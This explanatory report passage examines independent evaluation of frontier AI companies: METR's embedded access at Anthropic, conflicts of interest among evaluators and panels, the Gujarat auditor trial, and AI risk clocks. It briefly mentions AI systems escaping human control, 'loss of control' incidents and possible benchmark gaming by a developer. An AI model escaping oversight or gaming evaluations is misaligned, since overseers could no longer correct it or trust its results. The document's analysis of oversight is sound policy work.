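The effect on other employees may last longer. The pre-approved list arguably protects staff, because everyone on it knows that they may talk to Apollo, but employees also need to know which subjects they may discuss. Korbak's official role as METR's contact did not prevent a dispute about what he could share. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation but has no equivalent condition for the employees who talk to them.

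### Bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The daily routine is similar, since both kinds of inspector work on site and read internal files, but their legal powers are much less alike.

US federal law lets examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime. Regulators can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its managers, and the law protects bank employees who report violations to regulators. A bank can show its regulator legally privileged documents without losing the privilege in court. METR has none of these powers and cannot see Anthropic's privileged documents. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could object publicly but could not insist on staying.

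The number of evaluators matters too. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, points out that big banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects six evaluators at Anthropic to use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). His proposed test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

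Bank examination reports are confidential, while METR intends to publish its assessments. A bank examiner who finds a problem can order the bank to fix it, so the finding can be useful even if it stays secret. METR can influence a company only by persuading it or informing others, so every redaction weakens its influence. Legal powers do not guarantee that problems get fixed, however. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

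### Secrecy and public evidence

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Sam McCandlish feared that sharing it would help rivals go faster, and Anthropic says some of it could help malicious actors. Every outside organisation that holds such secrets is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models and ran up large charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR called these incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

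METR's post on confidentiality describes six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename (METR (2026)). These precautions strengthen the argument for sharing more information with METR, but they do not help readers check its conclusions.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of that evidence as possible. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. In her view, published evidence also lets outside scientists help set safety standards, and they gain much less than company employees do from moving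 fast. She adds that readers need the evidence to judge the evaluators, because if evaluators published only their verdicts, a company could hire a lenient one and nobody would notice.

Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. She wants readers to have to rely on evaluators' honesty, but not on their judgment on every difficult scientific question.

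McCandlish wants to hide information that speeds up AI development, while Cotra mostly wants companies to share information that makes it safer, so they disagree less than it first appears. An evaluator could publish details of a monitoring system and withhold a recipe for training. The hard cases are facts that bear on both speed and safety, and model architecture is the clearest example. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. A monitor would want to know about such a change for both reasons, but Anthropic does not show its architectures even to METR.

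Cotra also doubts that checking companies' claims is the best use of evaluators, because most claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have investigators look for evidence on open questions, as scientists do. Apollo's work at OpenAI focuses on four fixed claims, which will make its results easier to compare if other companies accept the same tests. But Apollo could miss a danger that none of the claims covers. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run is closer to what Cotra proposes.

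### What laws and accords require

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find an evaluator. But signing is voluntary, and the code does not fully settle how much access is appropriate. The Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover models used only inside a company, which are the ones outsiders most need to see.

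California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety rules and say how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but this protection would not cover a conversation with METR. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. METR's *Notes* lists a guide for company staff that covers these rules and Illinois' SB 315.

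The White House Accord is broader but weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. President Donald Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it is voluntary and gives outsiders no legal right of access. Anthropic and OpenAI could both cite it while granting very different levels of access.

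Government investigators may see more than outside evaluators can. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. Courts and the commission can compel a company to hand over documents it would never show an invited evaluator, but they look mostly at past conduct, and much of what they obtain may stay sealed.

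## How do monitors guard against conflicts of interest?

An evaluator with full access and the right to publish can still have reasons to slant its findings. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional, personal or political tie that could bias a monitor's judgement, or appear to. Having such a tie is not misconduct, and almost everyone in this small field has one.

The sums at stake are large. When METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much its research had sped up, Anthropic was planning a public stock offering for later that month. The offering could be the biggest ever, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An investor might have liked METR's finding, because faster research could lead to better products, or disliked it, because a company close to its own danger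 threshold is more likely to be regulated.

### Which way each tie pulls

| Tie | How it can arise | Likely effect on a report |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company pays for the assessment and can hire someone else next time | Kinder to the company |
| Equity | A staff member, adviser or donor owns shares | Whatever raises the share price |
| Ownership | A supplier, investor or rival of the company owns the monitor | Serves the owner, so kind to its partners and hard on its competitors |
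| Other business | The monitor's parent firm sells or installs the company's products | More reassuring |
| Job prospects | An evaluator hopes to work for the company | Milder criticism |
| Friendship or marriage | Evaluators and company staff belong to the same circle | Usually milder, though a falling-out can reverse it |
| National interest | A government tests its own country's companies and their foreign rivals | Lenient at home, harsh abroad |
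| Stake in alarm | Donors give more when the danger looks greater | Faster progress and higher risk |
| Stake in reassurance | Clients want to hear that AI is safe to buy | Lower risk |

A company may want an evaluator to describe its models as both the most capable and the safest on the market. An evaluator eager to please might therefore exaggerate progress and understate danger, so readers can't correct for the conflict of interest by adjusting every number in the same direction.

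Governments have conflicts of interest too. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That may well have been right, but the department also promotes American exports, so the same finding from a Swiss institute would have been more convincing. The British government, which runs the AI Security Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 about using their technology in public services.

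### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

The best-documented conflict of interest in AI measurement concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. At about the same time, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. Until then, the public had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for a benchmark used to test its own models.

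Most of the details emerged in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many people who had worked on the FrontierMath benchmark did not know of OpenAI's role. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 "holdout" problems that Epoch was still finalising. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically or named the company.

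Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six of the mathematicians who had contributed significantly did not know OpenAI would have access that its rivals lacked, and that most of them were unsure they would have taken part if they had known. Other critics worried that OpenAI could have trained o3 on the problems. Epoch relied on a verbal agreement to prevent this. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it finished its own tests.

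A company that promises not to train on the problems can still benefit from seeing them. It can use them to choose between two versions of a model, or to learn which kinds of mathematics its training data lack. None of this requires anyone at Epoch to change a score. The conflict came from the contract, which gave one company access to the problems and kept its competitors from knowing about that access.

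Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors. Epoch promised that people working on future projects would learn at the outset who was paying and who would see the data. It also kept the holdout set, which turned out to be the most useful change because it helps show whether a company has tuned its model to the problems the company can see. A model tuned this way should do better on those problems than on unseen ones of similar difficulty.

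Epoch ran this check in January 2026 on FrontierMath's hardest tier, where OpenAI had access to 28 problems and Epoch had held back 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%), whereas tuning on the 28 would have raised its score on those problems. The samples are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but the result is still much better evidence than a verbal agreement. The check could not repair the other damage, because some contributors object to helping OpenAI even if it didn't cheat.

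Epoch has continued to take industry money, including money from Google DeepMind for the paper behind Epoch's capabilities index, but Epoch says DeepMind owns no part of the index.

### Who pays for tests and indexes

AI companies often fund outside tests. *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*, a French report, describes a programme that Anthropic launched in July 2024 to pay outside organisations to build evaluations of advanced abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or deceiving people. Anthropic said, correctly, that demand for good evaluations exceeded supply, and it still does. But a company that chooses which proposals to fund also influences which abilities get tested. This bias is hard to spot because every published score may be accurate.

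Stanford's AI Index has a milder form of the same problem. Its supporters have included Google, OpenAI and the consultancy McKinsey, and its steering committee has included Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. The index names its supporters in the report and publishes the data behind its charts. Most of its figures come from other sources, so readers can check them against the originals.

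Publishing the data reveals less about what the editors left out. There is no sign that funders have dictated these omissions, and the 2026 edition included a finding unfavorable to the companies that make the most capable models, which it found to be among the least transparent. Still, an index with corporate supporters could reduce suspicion by publishing the measures it rejected each year, with reasons.

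### METR's rules about money

METR refuses payment from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, or donations made at their direction (METR's own account of its funding). It names many of its donors and says its reports will disclose any conflict it has not been able to remove. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (METR's list of updates).

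METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which let it use their models without charge for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. With $71 million, it could pay for much of its use of public models. But it couldn't buy access to unreleased models at any price, so its accounts don't show its most important dependence on the companies.

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, made nearly the opposite choice. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations that hire it to pay a fair market rate, because it believes evaluators deserve proper pay and the field should grow into an industry like other kinds of auditing. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments outside the contract from companies it evaluates. It also removes anyone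 with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

Each organisation's rules address a conflict of interest that the other's don't. Apollo's ban on side benefits would arguably cover the free tokens METR uses for general research. METR's ban on fees removes the hope of a repeat contract, which remains under Apollo's rules even when no single payment depends on a verdict. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can take investors. Its rule against investments from the companies it evaluates therefore matters more than it did when Apollo was a nonprofit project.

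Donors can have conflicts too. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this does not rule out money from their investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also invested. METR's listed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded.

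It's unclear which way donations from Anthropic shareholders would bias METR. These donors gain if Anthropic looks safe and successful, but they also fund research into the dangers of AI and may expect METR to find some. Publishing donors' holdings in AI companies next to their names would let readers judge the conflict of interest.

### Shares, friends and a job offer

Mother Jones reports that no METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time of the eleven-week assessment. People who come from a private company can find it difficult to get rid of their shares. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once held OpenAI equity and has written that she had only occasional chances to sell it. OpenAI did not let her donate it, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of it. Such a pledge reduces a person's financial stake but does not remove it, since someone who has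 pledged 80% of $1 million in shares still gains $20,000 if the price rises by 10%.

Conflict-of-interest rules also have to cover families and advisers. As of September 2025, METR's online biography of Holden Karnofsky, an unpaid adviser, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI, which METR assesses. Nothing published suggests that either marriage has influenced a report. As Mother Jones notes, METR conceded in May that members of its team are socially close to people who work at the companies.

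Many organisations ask staff to disclose only financial interests. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, required staff who investigated grants to list close friends, romantic partners, family, former employers and mentors where these relationships overlapped with their work, and to update the list every year. A monitor could adopt almost the same rule. The lists need not be public, since few people want to publish their friendships, but someone with no part in the assessment should read them before the monitor picks a team.

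METR's rules had their hardest test during the Anthropic project, when one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic. The co-author declined the offer, and METR disclosed it in the report. METR has since updated its policy to require anyone in this position to step aside.

The new rule is an improvement, since a person considering a job offer has an obvious reason not to annoy the company. But according to Mother Jones, METR's team at Anthropic had four researchers, so one recusal would have removed a quarter of the team, along with whatever that person had learned. A company could even get rid of its most troublesome evaluator by offering them a job. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic did this, but the rule should not depend on companies' good intentions. A simple addition would be for the company to promise not to recruit evaluators during the assessment or for some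 months afterwards.

Recusal also does nothing about job offers that staff only hope to get. Barnes has written that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, because checking the companies' arguments requires people who closely follow the latest safety research. Such people can also leave to start businesses that serve the companies, as Besiroglu and two colleagues did in 2025 when they left Epoch to found Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI developers. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A similar rule would make a monitor's staff more independent, but it might deter some of the best candidates from joining.

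The terms inside Anthropic also bar METR staff who collaborate with the company on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). This rule mainly protects secrets, but it also keeps the findings away from colleagues who have a friendlier working relationship with Anthropic. The drawback is that fewer people at METR can check the findings before publication.

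### Accenture and Hugging Face

According to Clubic, Anthropic says its evaluators must hold no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with Accenture is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The Straits Times reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money "should come from pooled or government sources".

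If Anthropic's whole contribution went to Accenture as fees, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, and could survive losing it. But the same sum would be enormous for Faculty, the Accenture business that does the evaluating, which had about 400 employees when Accenture bought it. Faculty's managers would feel pressure to keep the money even if Accenture's board did not.

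Accenture also has more at stake than the fee. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients and train about 30,000 of its own staff. A report that Claude was dangerous would hurt that business. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out an evaluator with "other significant commercial business" of this kind, so Accenture appears to fail its test even if the evaluation is excellent. Faculty can still do useful technical work, such as trying to make models misbehave, where another team can repeat the attack, but it is a poor choice to give an overall verdict on whether Anthropic's risks are acceptable.

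Hugging Face would have more complicated conflicts of interest. NDTV reported in October that Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face about its becoming an evaluator. The month before, Nvidia had confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. Nvidia makes many of the chips that run Anthropic's models, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Nvidia would benefit from a report that let Anthropic keep growing. But Hugging Face's own business is hosting models that anyone can download, many of which compete with Claude, so it could also benefit from a report that made Anthropic look bad.

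These interests would do the least harm if Hugging Face had a narrow assignment, such as studying how agents break into a company's systems, where it has rare experience as a victim. They would matter much more if it had to judge whether Anthropic should slow down and buy fewer chips. An evaluator's ownership can also change. Faculty, for example, was an independent company until Accenture acquired it in 2026. An evaluation agreement should therefore end, or at least be reviewed again, whenever the evaluator changes owners.

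### Rules for panel members

The problem for panels, unlike evaluators, is that the people who know most about AI often work for AI companies or depend on them for computing power. The UN panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations (Minkara, 2026). The resolution that created the panel allows no more than two members to share a nationality or affiliation, and excludes UN employees. Members must also disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

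The cap stops any one country or employer from dominating the panel, but an industry still could, since twenty members from twenty different AI companies would satisfy it. Disclosure is the only protection against industry dominance, and its value depends on who sees the declarations and what happens after they are filed. The resolution does not give a detailed procedure for deciding when a member has to step aside, and the links to AI investors that Byline Times reported show why the panel needs one.

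The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 after an outside review criticised it for having none. The policy applies to the panel's elected leaders, lead authors, review editors and technical staff. They fill in a form about their professional, financial and other interests and update it every year. Someone with a conflict that can't be resolved normally cannot serve. The policy makes an exception for a person whose contribution is unique, provided the IPCC can manage the conflict and discloses it. Members of the committee that considers conflicts step aside from their own cases, and authors should not approve their own text on a government's behalf.

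The IPCC allocates seats for its elected leaders by region and seeks a balance of countries among its authors, but it has no limit like the UN panel's, which allows at most two members per nationality or employer. The IPCC keeps conflict-of-interest declarations confidential, which probably makes people more candid but means the public has to trust the committee.

A 2011 case shows what such rules are for. The IPCC announced that renewable sources could supply almost 80% of the world's energy by 2050, a figure from one of the most optimistic scenarios it had reviewed. Sven Teske, a Greenpeace campaigner, had helped write that scenario and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. The scenario may have been sound, and the report considered many others, but critics could dismiss the figure because of who had helped produce it.

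AI panels are likely to have to assess their own members' claims often, since most leading experts have published on how fast AI is advancing or how dangerous it is. Yoshua Bengio, who has a leading role on both AI panels, also founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build a safer kind of AI. Evidence that today's agents are dangerous strengthens the case for its work. The IPCC does not treat a sincere opinion as a conflict if the person gains nothing from it, which is sensible because a stricter rule would exclude most experts. A workable rule for AI panels would let members explain their own research to colleagues but have someone else write the paragraph that assesses it.

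### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

Most of these rules rest on common sense rather than evidence. The best experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year trial that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator.

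Gujarat already required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo and her colleagues randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, auditors were assigned at random, and a central pool paid them a fixed fee that covered the cost of a proper audit. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random 20% of the sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

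Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit on particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. A clean report was almost no evidence that a factory complied. Out of 100 factories, 93 got a clean report, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. Someone who knew only the overall rate would have put a factory's chance of being over the limit at 59%, and a clean report should have lowered this only to about 56%.

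The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was actually over the limit. Better staff alone don't explain the difference, because firms that audited factories under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The factories also cut pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Gujarat later adopted random assignment more widely.

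A short calculation shows why repeat measurements help. Suppose an auditor gains g from a false report, a second team checks with probability r, and an auditor who is caught loses L. Lying pays only if

g > r × L

To deter lying when one report in five gets a second check, the penalty for being caught must be more than five times the gain from the lie, and more than fifty times if only one in fifty is checked. Much of the evidence behind METR's findings at Anthropic can't be checked publicly, so the chance of a second check on it is close to zero.

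### How far the trial applies to AI

The trial supports not letting a company choose its own evaluator, even an unpaid one. METR receives no fee from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic to invite it back, much as an auditor in Gujarat needed next year's contract. Duflo and her colleagues changed the assignment, payment and checking of auditors together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect than the 80% found in the trial.

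Pollution is also easier to measure than AI progress. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. Another team could roughly repeat METR's benchmark tests if Anthropic gave it the same models, but METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up is a judgement on which honest experts could differ widely. For judgements like this, a bonus for matching the second team would be harmful because it would reward evaluators for guessing what others will say.

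Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had them, but only a few organisations can investigate a leading AI company from the inside, and they have different specialities. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has warned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight of AI, according to The Straits Times. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he is right to the extent that choosing at random from a small group of evaluators who all know one another would be a weak safeguard. Narrow jobs, such as rerunning a benchmark or checking a company's computing figures, could be randomly assigned among many more universities and testing firms.

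Finally, Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory or shut it down, so an honest report had consequences. If no regulator can act on their findings, better AI evaluators might produce more honest reports without making any company safer. Those reports would still be useful to a monitor whose task is to inform the public.

### Matching remedies to conflicts

| Conflict | Most useful remedy | What it leaves |
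|---|---|---|
| Payment | A fund that all developers pay into, fixed fees, and an outside body that assigns evaluators | The company still controls access unless the law says otherwise |
| Equity | No shares for staff or their households; disclosure of donors' holdings | Small stakes through pension funds once a company is listed |
| A funder that owns the test | Disclosure before work starts, and a holdout set | The funder's influence on which abilities get a test |
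| Ownership and other business | Exclusion from overall verdicts, with a new review after any takeover | Few large consultancies without AI clients |
| Job prospects | Recusal after an offer, a ban on recruiting during the work, a waiting period | The hope of a later offer |
| Friendship or marriage | Private lists, updated yearly, and recusal | Loyalty to a shared social circle |
| National interest | Joint tests by several countries | Interests that allies share |
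| Stake in alarm or reassurance | Predictions published before the work, and evaluators with opposing views | Sincere convictions |

A fund that all developers pay into would make the biggest difference for the least effort, because companies already say they want one. Each developer could contribute according to the computing power it uses for training, and a body with no developers on its board would pick the evaluators. Payments would have to continue for a fixed term, whatever the evaluators found.

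Disclosure is the simplest remedy for a conflict of interest, but also the one most easily overrated. It helps readers who know how to take the conflict into account. For example, Mother Jones ends its article on METR by disclosing that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so readers can examine the article's criticism of AI companies more carefully. But readers can't work out how many percentage points to subtract from an estimate because an evaluator's friend works at the company. Monitors should therefore remove conflicts where they reasonably can, rather than only disclose them.

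No conflict-of-interest rule can control what monitors believe. METR describes its mission partly in terms of humanity losing control of AI, and people who doubt that danger seldom apply to work there. Its staff did not expect the doubling they found at Anthropic, but it was a sign of more danger. An unexpected sign of less danger would be a harder test of their independence. Monitors could ask a known sceptic to examine the same evidence and publish a dissent, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends for disagreements between evaluators.

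Evaluators will also depend on companies for access as long as companies can withdraw it. A law could give evaluators a right of access, but they would then depend on a government, which may want its own country's companies to win.

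## Can the risk be shown on a clock?

Few people will read an independent evaluator's report, but a clock takes only a moment to read. The Doomsday Clock has warned of nuclear war since 1947, and newspapers around the world report it when the hand moves. Since 2024, IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, has run a similar clock for the risk of AGI escaping human control.

### The Doomsday Clock

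The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock for the cover of the first magazine issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project had helped to found two years earlier. According to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, she set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", so every later setting has moved from a starting point chosen for its looks.

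Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor, moved the Doomsday Clock to three minutes to midnight after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and he decided every change until he died in 1973. The Bulletin's board of directors then took over. In 2008 that board voted to split in two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' page *Science and Security Board*, and one of the two, the Science and Security Board, has set the clock since. Its members are experts in nuclear technology, climate science and global security. They reconsider the setting once a year, consulting other specialists and a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Mint, *What is the Doomsday clock?*, 2026).

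Midnight originally meant nuclear war. In 2007 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists added climate change and dangers from new technologies, so midnight now stands for any man-made global catastrophe. The hand was farthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, after the Cold War ended and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals. On 27 January 2026 the board moved it from 89 seconds to 85, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's website still showed 85 seconds alongside its November 2026 issue.

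AI was one of the reasons for the January move. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board worries that armed forces may come to depend on AI when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. It also reports concern that someone could use AI to design new pathogens, and expects AI-made disinformation to hinder efforts against other threats. It criticises the US government for revoking an order on AI safety. These points are all about the use and misuse of AI that exists or soon will. The board's text on AI does not mention AGI, so the clock does not show how close AGI is.

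### IMD's AI Safety Clock

IMD launched its AGI clock in September 2024, set at 29 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2024). Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled AGI" could do significant harm. IMD uses the term for a system that excels at cognitive tasks, works without supervision and can act on the physical world. The usual definitions of AGI don't require physical work, so AGI in the usual sense could arrive while this clock was still some way from midnight.

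It is hard to say exactly what would count as midnight. IMD (2025) describes it both as the point where uncontrolled AGI could pose serious threats and as the moment when AGI could become uncontrollable. In the first description, the AGI is already out of control, so people could easily disagree about when midnight had arrived.

The team at IMD considers three dimensions. "Sophistication" means how well AI reasons and solves problems, "autonomy" means how far it works without people, and "execution" means how much it can affect the world through robots, infrastructure, social networks or weapons. The team follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds on its own dashboard. It also draws on desk research and expert opinion, and considers laws and company safety policies (IMD's *AI Safety Clock*). Michael Wade, a professor of strategy, directs the centre that runs the clock. On the clock's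 page, IMD mentions independent experts but doesn't name them, and it gives no formula or weights for turning the three dimensions into minutes.

| Setting | Minutes to midnight | IMD's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models, early AI agents, little effect on the physical world |
| December 2024 | 26 | Open-source models, competition in AI hardware, better agents, AI companies' ties to the military |
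| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap and powerful models such as DeepSeek's, many more agents, US deregulation, companies putting sales before safety |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5 and other new models, agents in large companies, AI weapons, humanoid robots |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four major models in 25 days, agents in mainstream business software, AI in infrastructure and weapons, diverging US and EU rules |

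IMD (2026) announced the latest setting on 16 March. The clock's page still showed 18 minutes on 5 September, and IMD does not appear to have announced a new setting that autumn.

IMD presented the four-minute move of September 2025 as the clock's biggest leap, but that move covered almost seven months. The hand advanced by about one minute a month until February 2025, about 0.6 minutes a month until September, and 0.3 a month until March 2026. The clock has been slowing down, while METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Both findings can be right, because IMD also considers robots and regulation, and METR studied one company. But someone who watched only the clock would not have suspected that AI progress had sped up.

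### Who pays for the AI clock?

IMD launched the clock from its center then called the TONOMUS Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation. An earlier version of IMD's *AI Safety Clock* shows that Wade's professorship also carried the TONOMUS name in May 2025. TONOMUS is a technology company that grew out of NEOM, a development project owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. By September 2026, the clock's page no longer mentioned TONOMUS. IMD does not name another sponsor there or say what TONOMUS contributed.

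In its September 2025 announcement, IMD said that the authors wrote under the principles of academic freedom and that TONOMUS did not necessarily share their views. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers can't judge how much the centre depended on the money without knowing the amount. It is also unclear whether the sponsorship would move the clock's hand forwards or back.

IMD's own interest is easier to identify, because it sells AI courses to executives and advertises them on the clock's page. In the September 2025 announcement, its dean of executive education said that leaders "must be AI-literate". A manager who finds the clock alarming may well sign up for a course. That is a good reason for the team to publish how it chooses the clock's settings, though it doesn't show that they are exaggerated.

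### Neither a probability nor a date

UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes the Doomsday Clock as representing "how much time humanity has left to avert global catastrophe". The 85 seconds are not literal, so readers have to interpret the setting as something else, most naturally a probability or a date.

Any probability read from the clock depends on how much of the dial the reader counts. At 18 minutes to midnight, the hand has completed 70% of the last hour, 97.5% of the last 12 hours and 98.75% of the day. None of these percentages is the chance that uncontrolled AGI will cause harm. IMD also doesn't give the period a probability would need, since a steady 2% chance per year comes to about 18% over ten years.

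The two clocks cannot be compared with each other either, because the organisations do not use a common scale. At 18 minutes, IMD's clock is farther from midnight than the Doomsday Clock has ever been, even in 1991, its most hopeful year. That does not show that uncontrolled AGI is less worrying now than nuclear war was then.

One can get a date from IMD's settings by dividing the remaining 18 minutes by the number of minutes the hand moved per month. The date depends on which months one uses to calculate that rate.

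| Period used | Minutes per month | Implied midnight |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to February 2025 | 1.00 | September 2027 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.75 | March 2028 |
| September 2024 to March 2026 | 0.61 | August 2028 |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 0.33 | September 2030 |

The earliest and latest dates are three years apart, although they all come from the same five settings. The time left shrank by 38% between September 2024 and March 2026. If it keeps shrinking by 38% every 18 months, the clock will stand at about seven minutes to midnight in March 2029 and never reach midnight. A curve with this constant rate of decline fits the five settings slightly better than a straight line does.

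The implied date also depends on where the clock started. If IMD had started it at 40 minutes to midnight and made the same moves, it would now stand at 29, and the average pace since launch would put midnight in early 2030 instead of August 2028. IMD describes what its actual starting point of 29 minutes reflected, but doesn't explain why the same evidence could not have justified 40.

Nothing in IMD's published method supports any of these dates. They all depend on the hand following a regular curve, but IMD moves it by judgement, and Wade says effective regulation could move it back. IMD denies that it is predicting anything and compares forecasting uncontrolled AGI to "placing a bet on the lottery". A journalist who works out an arrival date from the clock is therefore misusing it, though the countdown to midnight makes that mistake easy.

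### The objections

Critics have dismissed the Doomsday Clock as a stunt based on subjective assessments, according to The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* (2026). The Clock's makers have never hidden that they rely on judgement. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told The Walrus that the time doesn't come from "feeding data into computers and pumping out a number" (*The Doomsday Clock*). Judgement without a formula can be respectable. The Bank of England's committee also sets interest rates by judgement, but it publishes each member's vote, so outsiders can see how far the members disagreed.

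IMD defends its mixture of data and opinion by citing research that found combined assessments more accurate, especially when each assessor works independently. That is a good argument for asking several experts, but readers of the clock see only one number, so they can't tell whether the experts worked independently or whether some wanted 10 minutes and others 40. IMD could publish each expert's preferred setting with almost no extra work.

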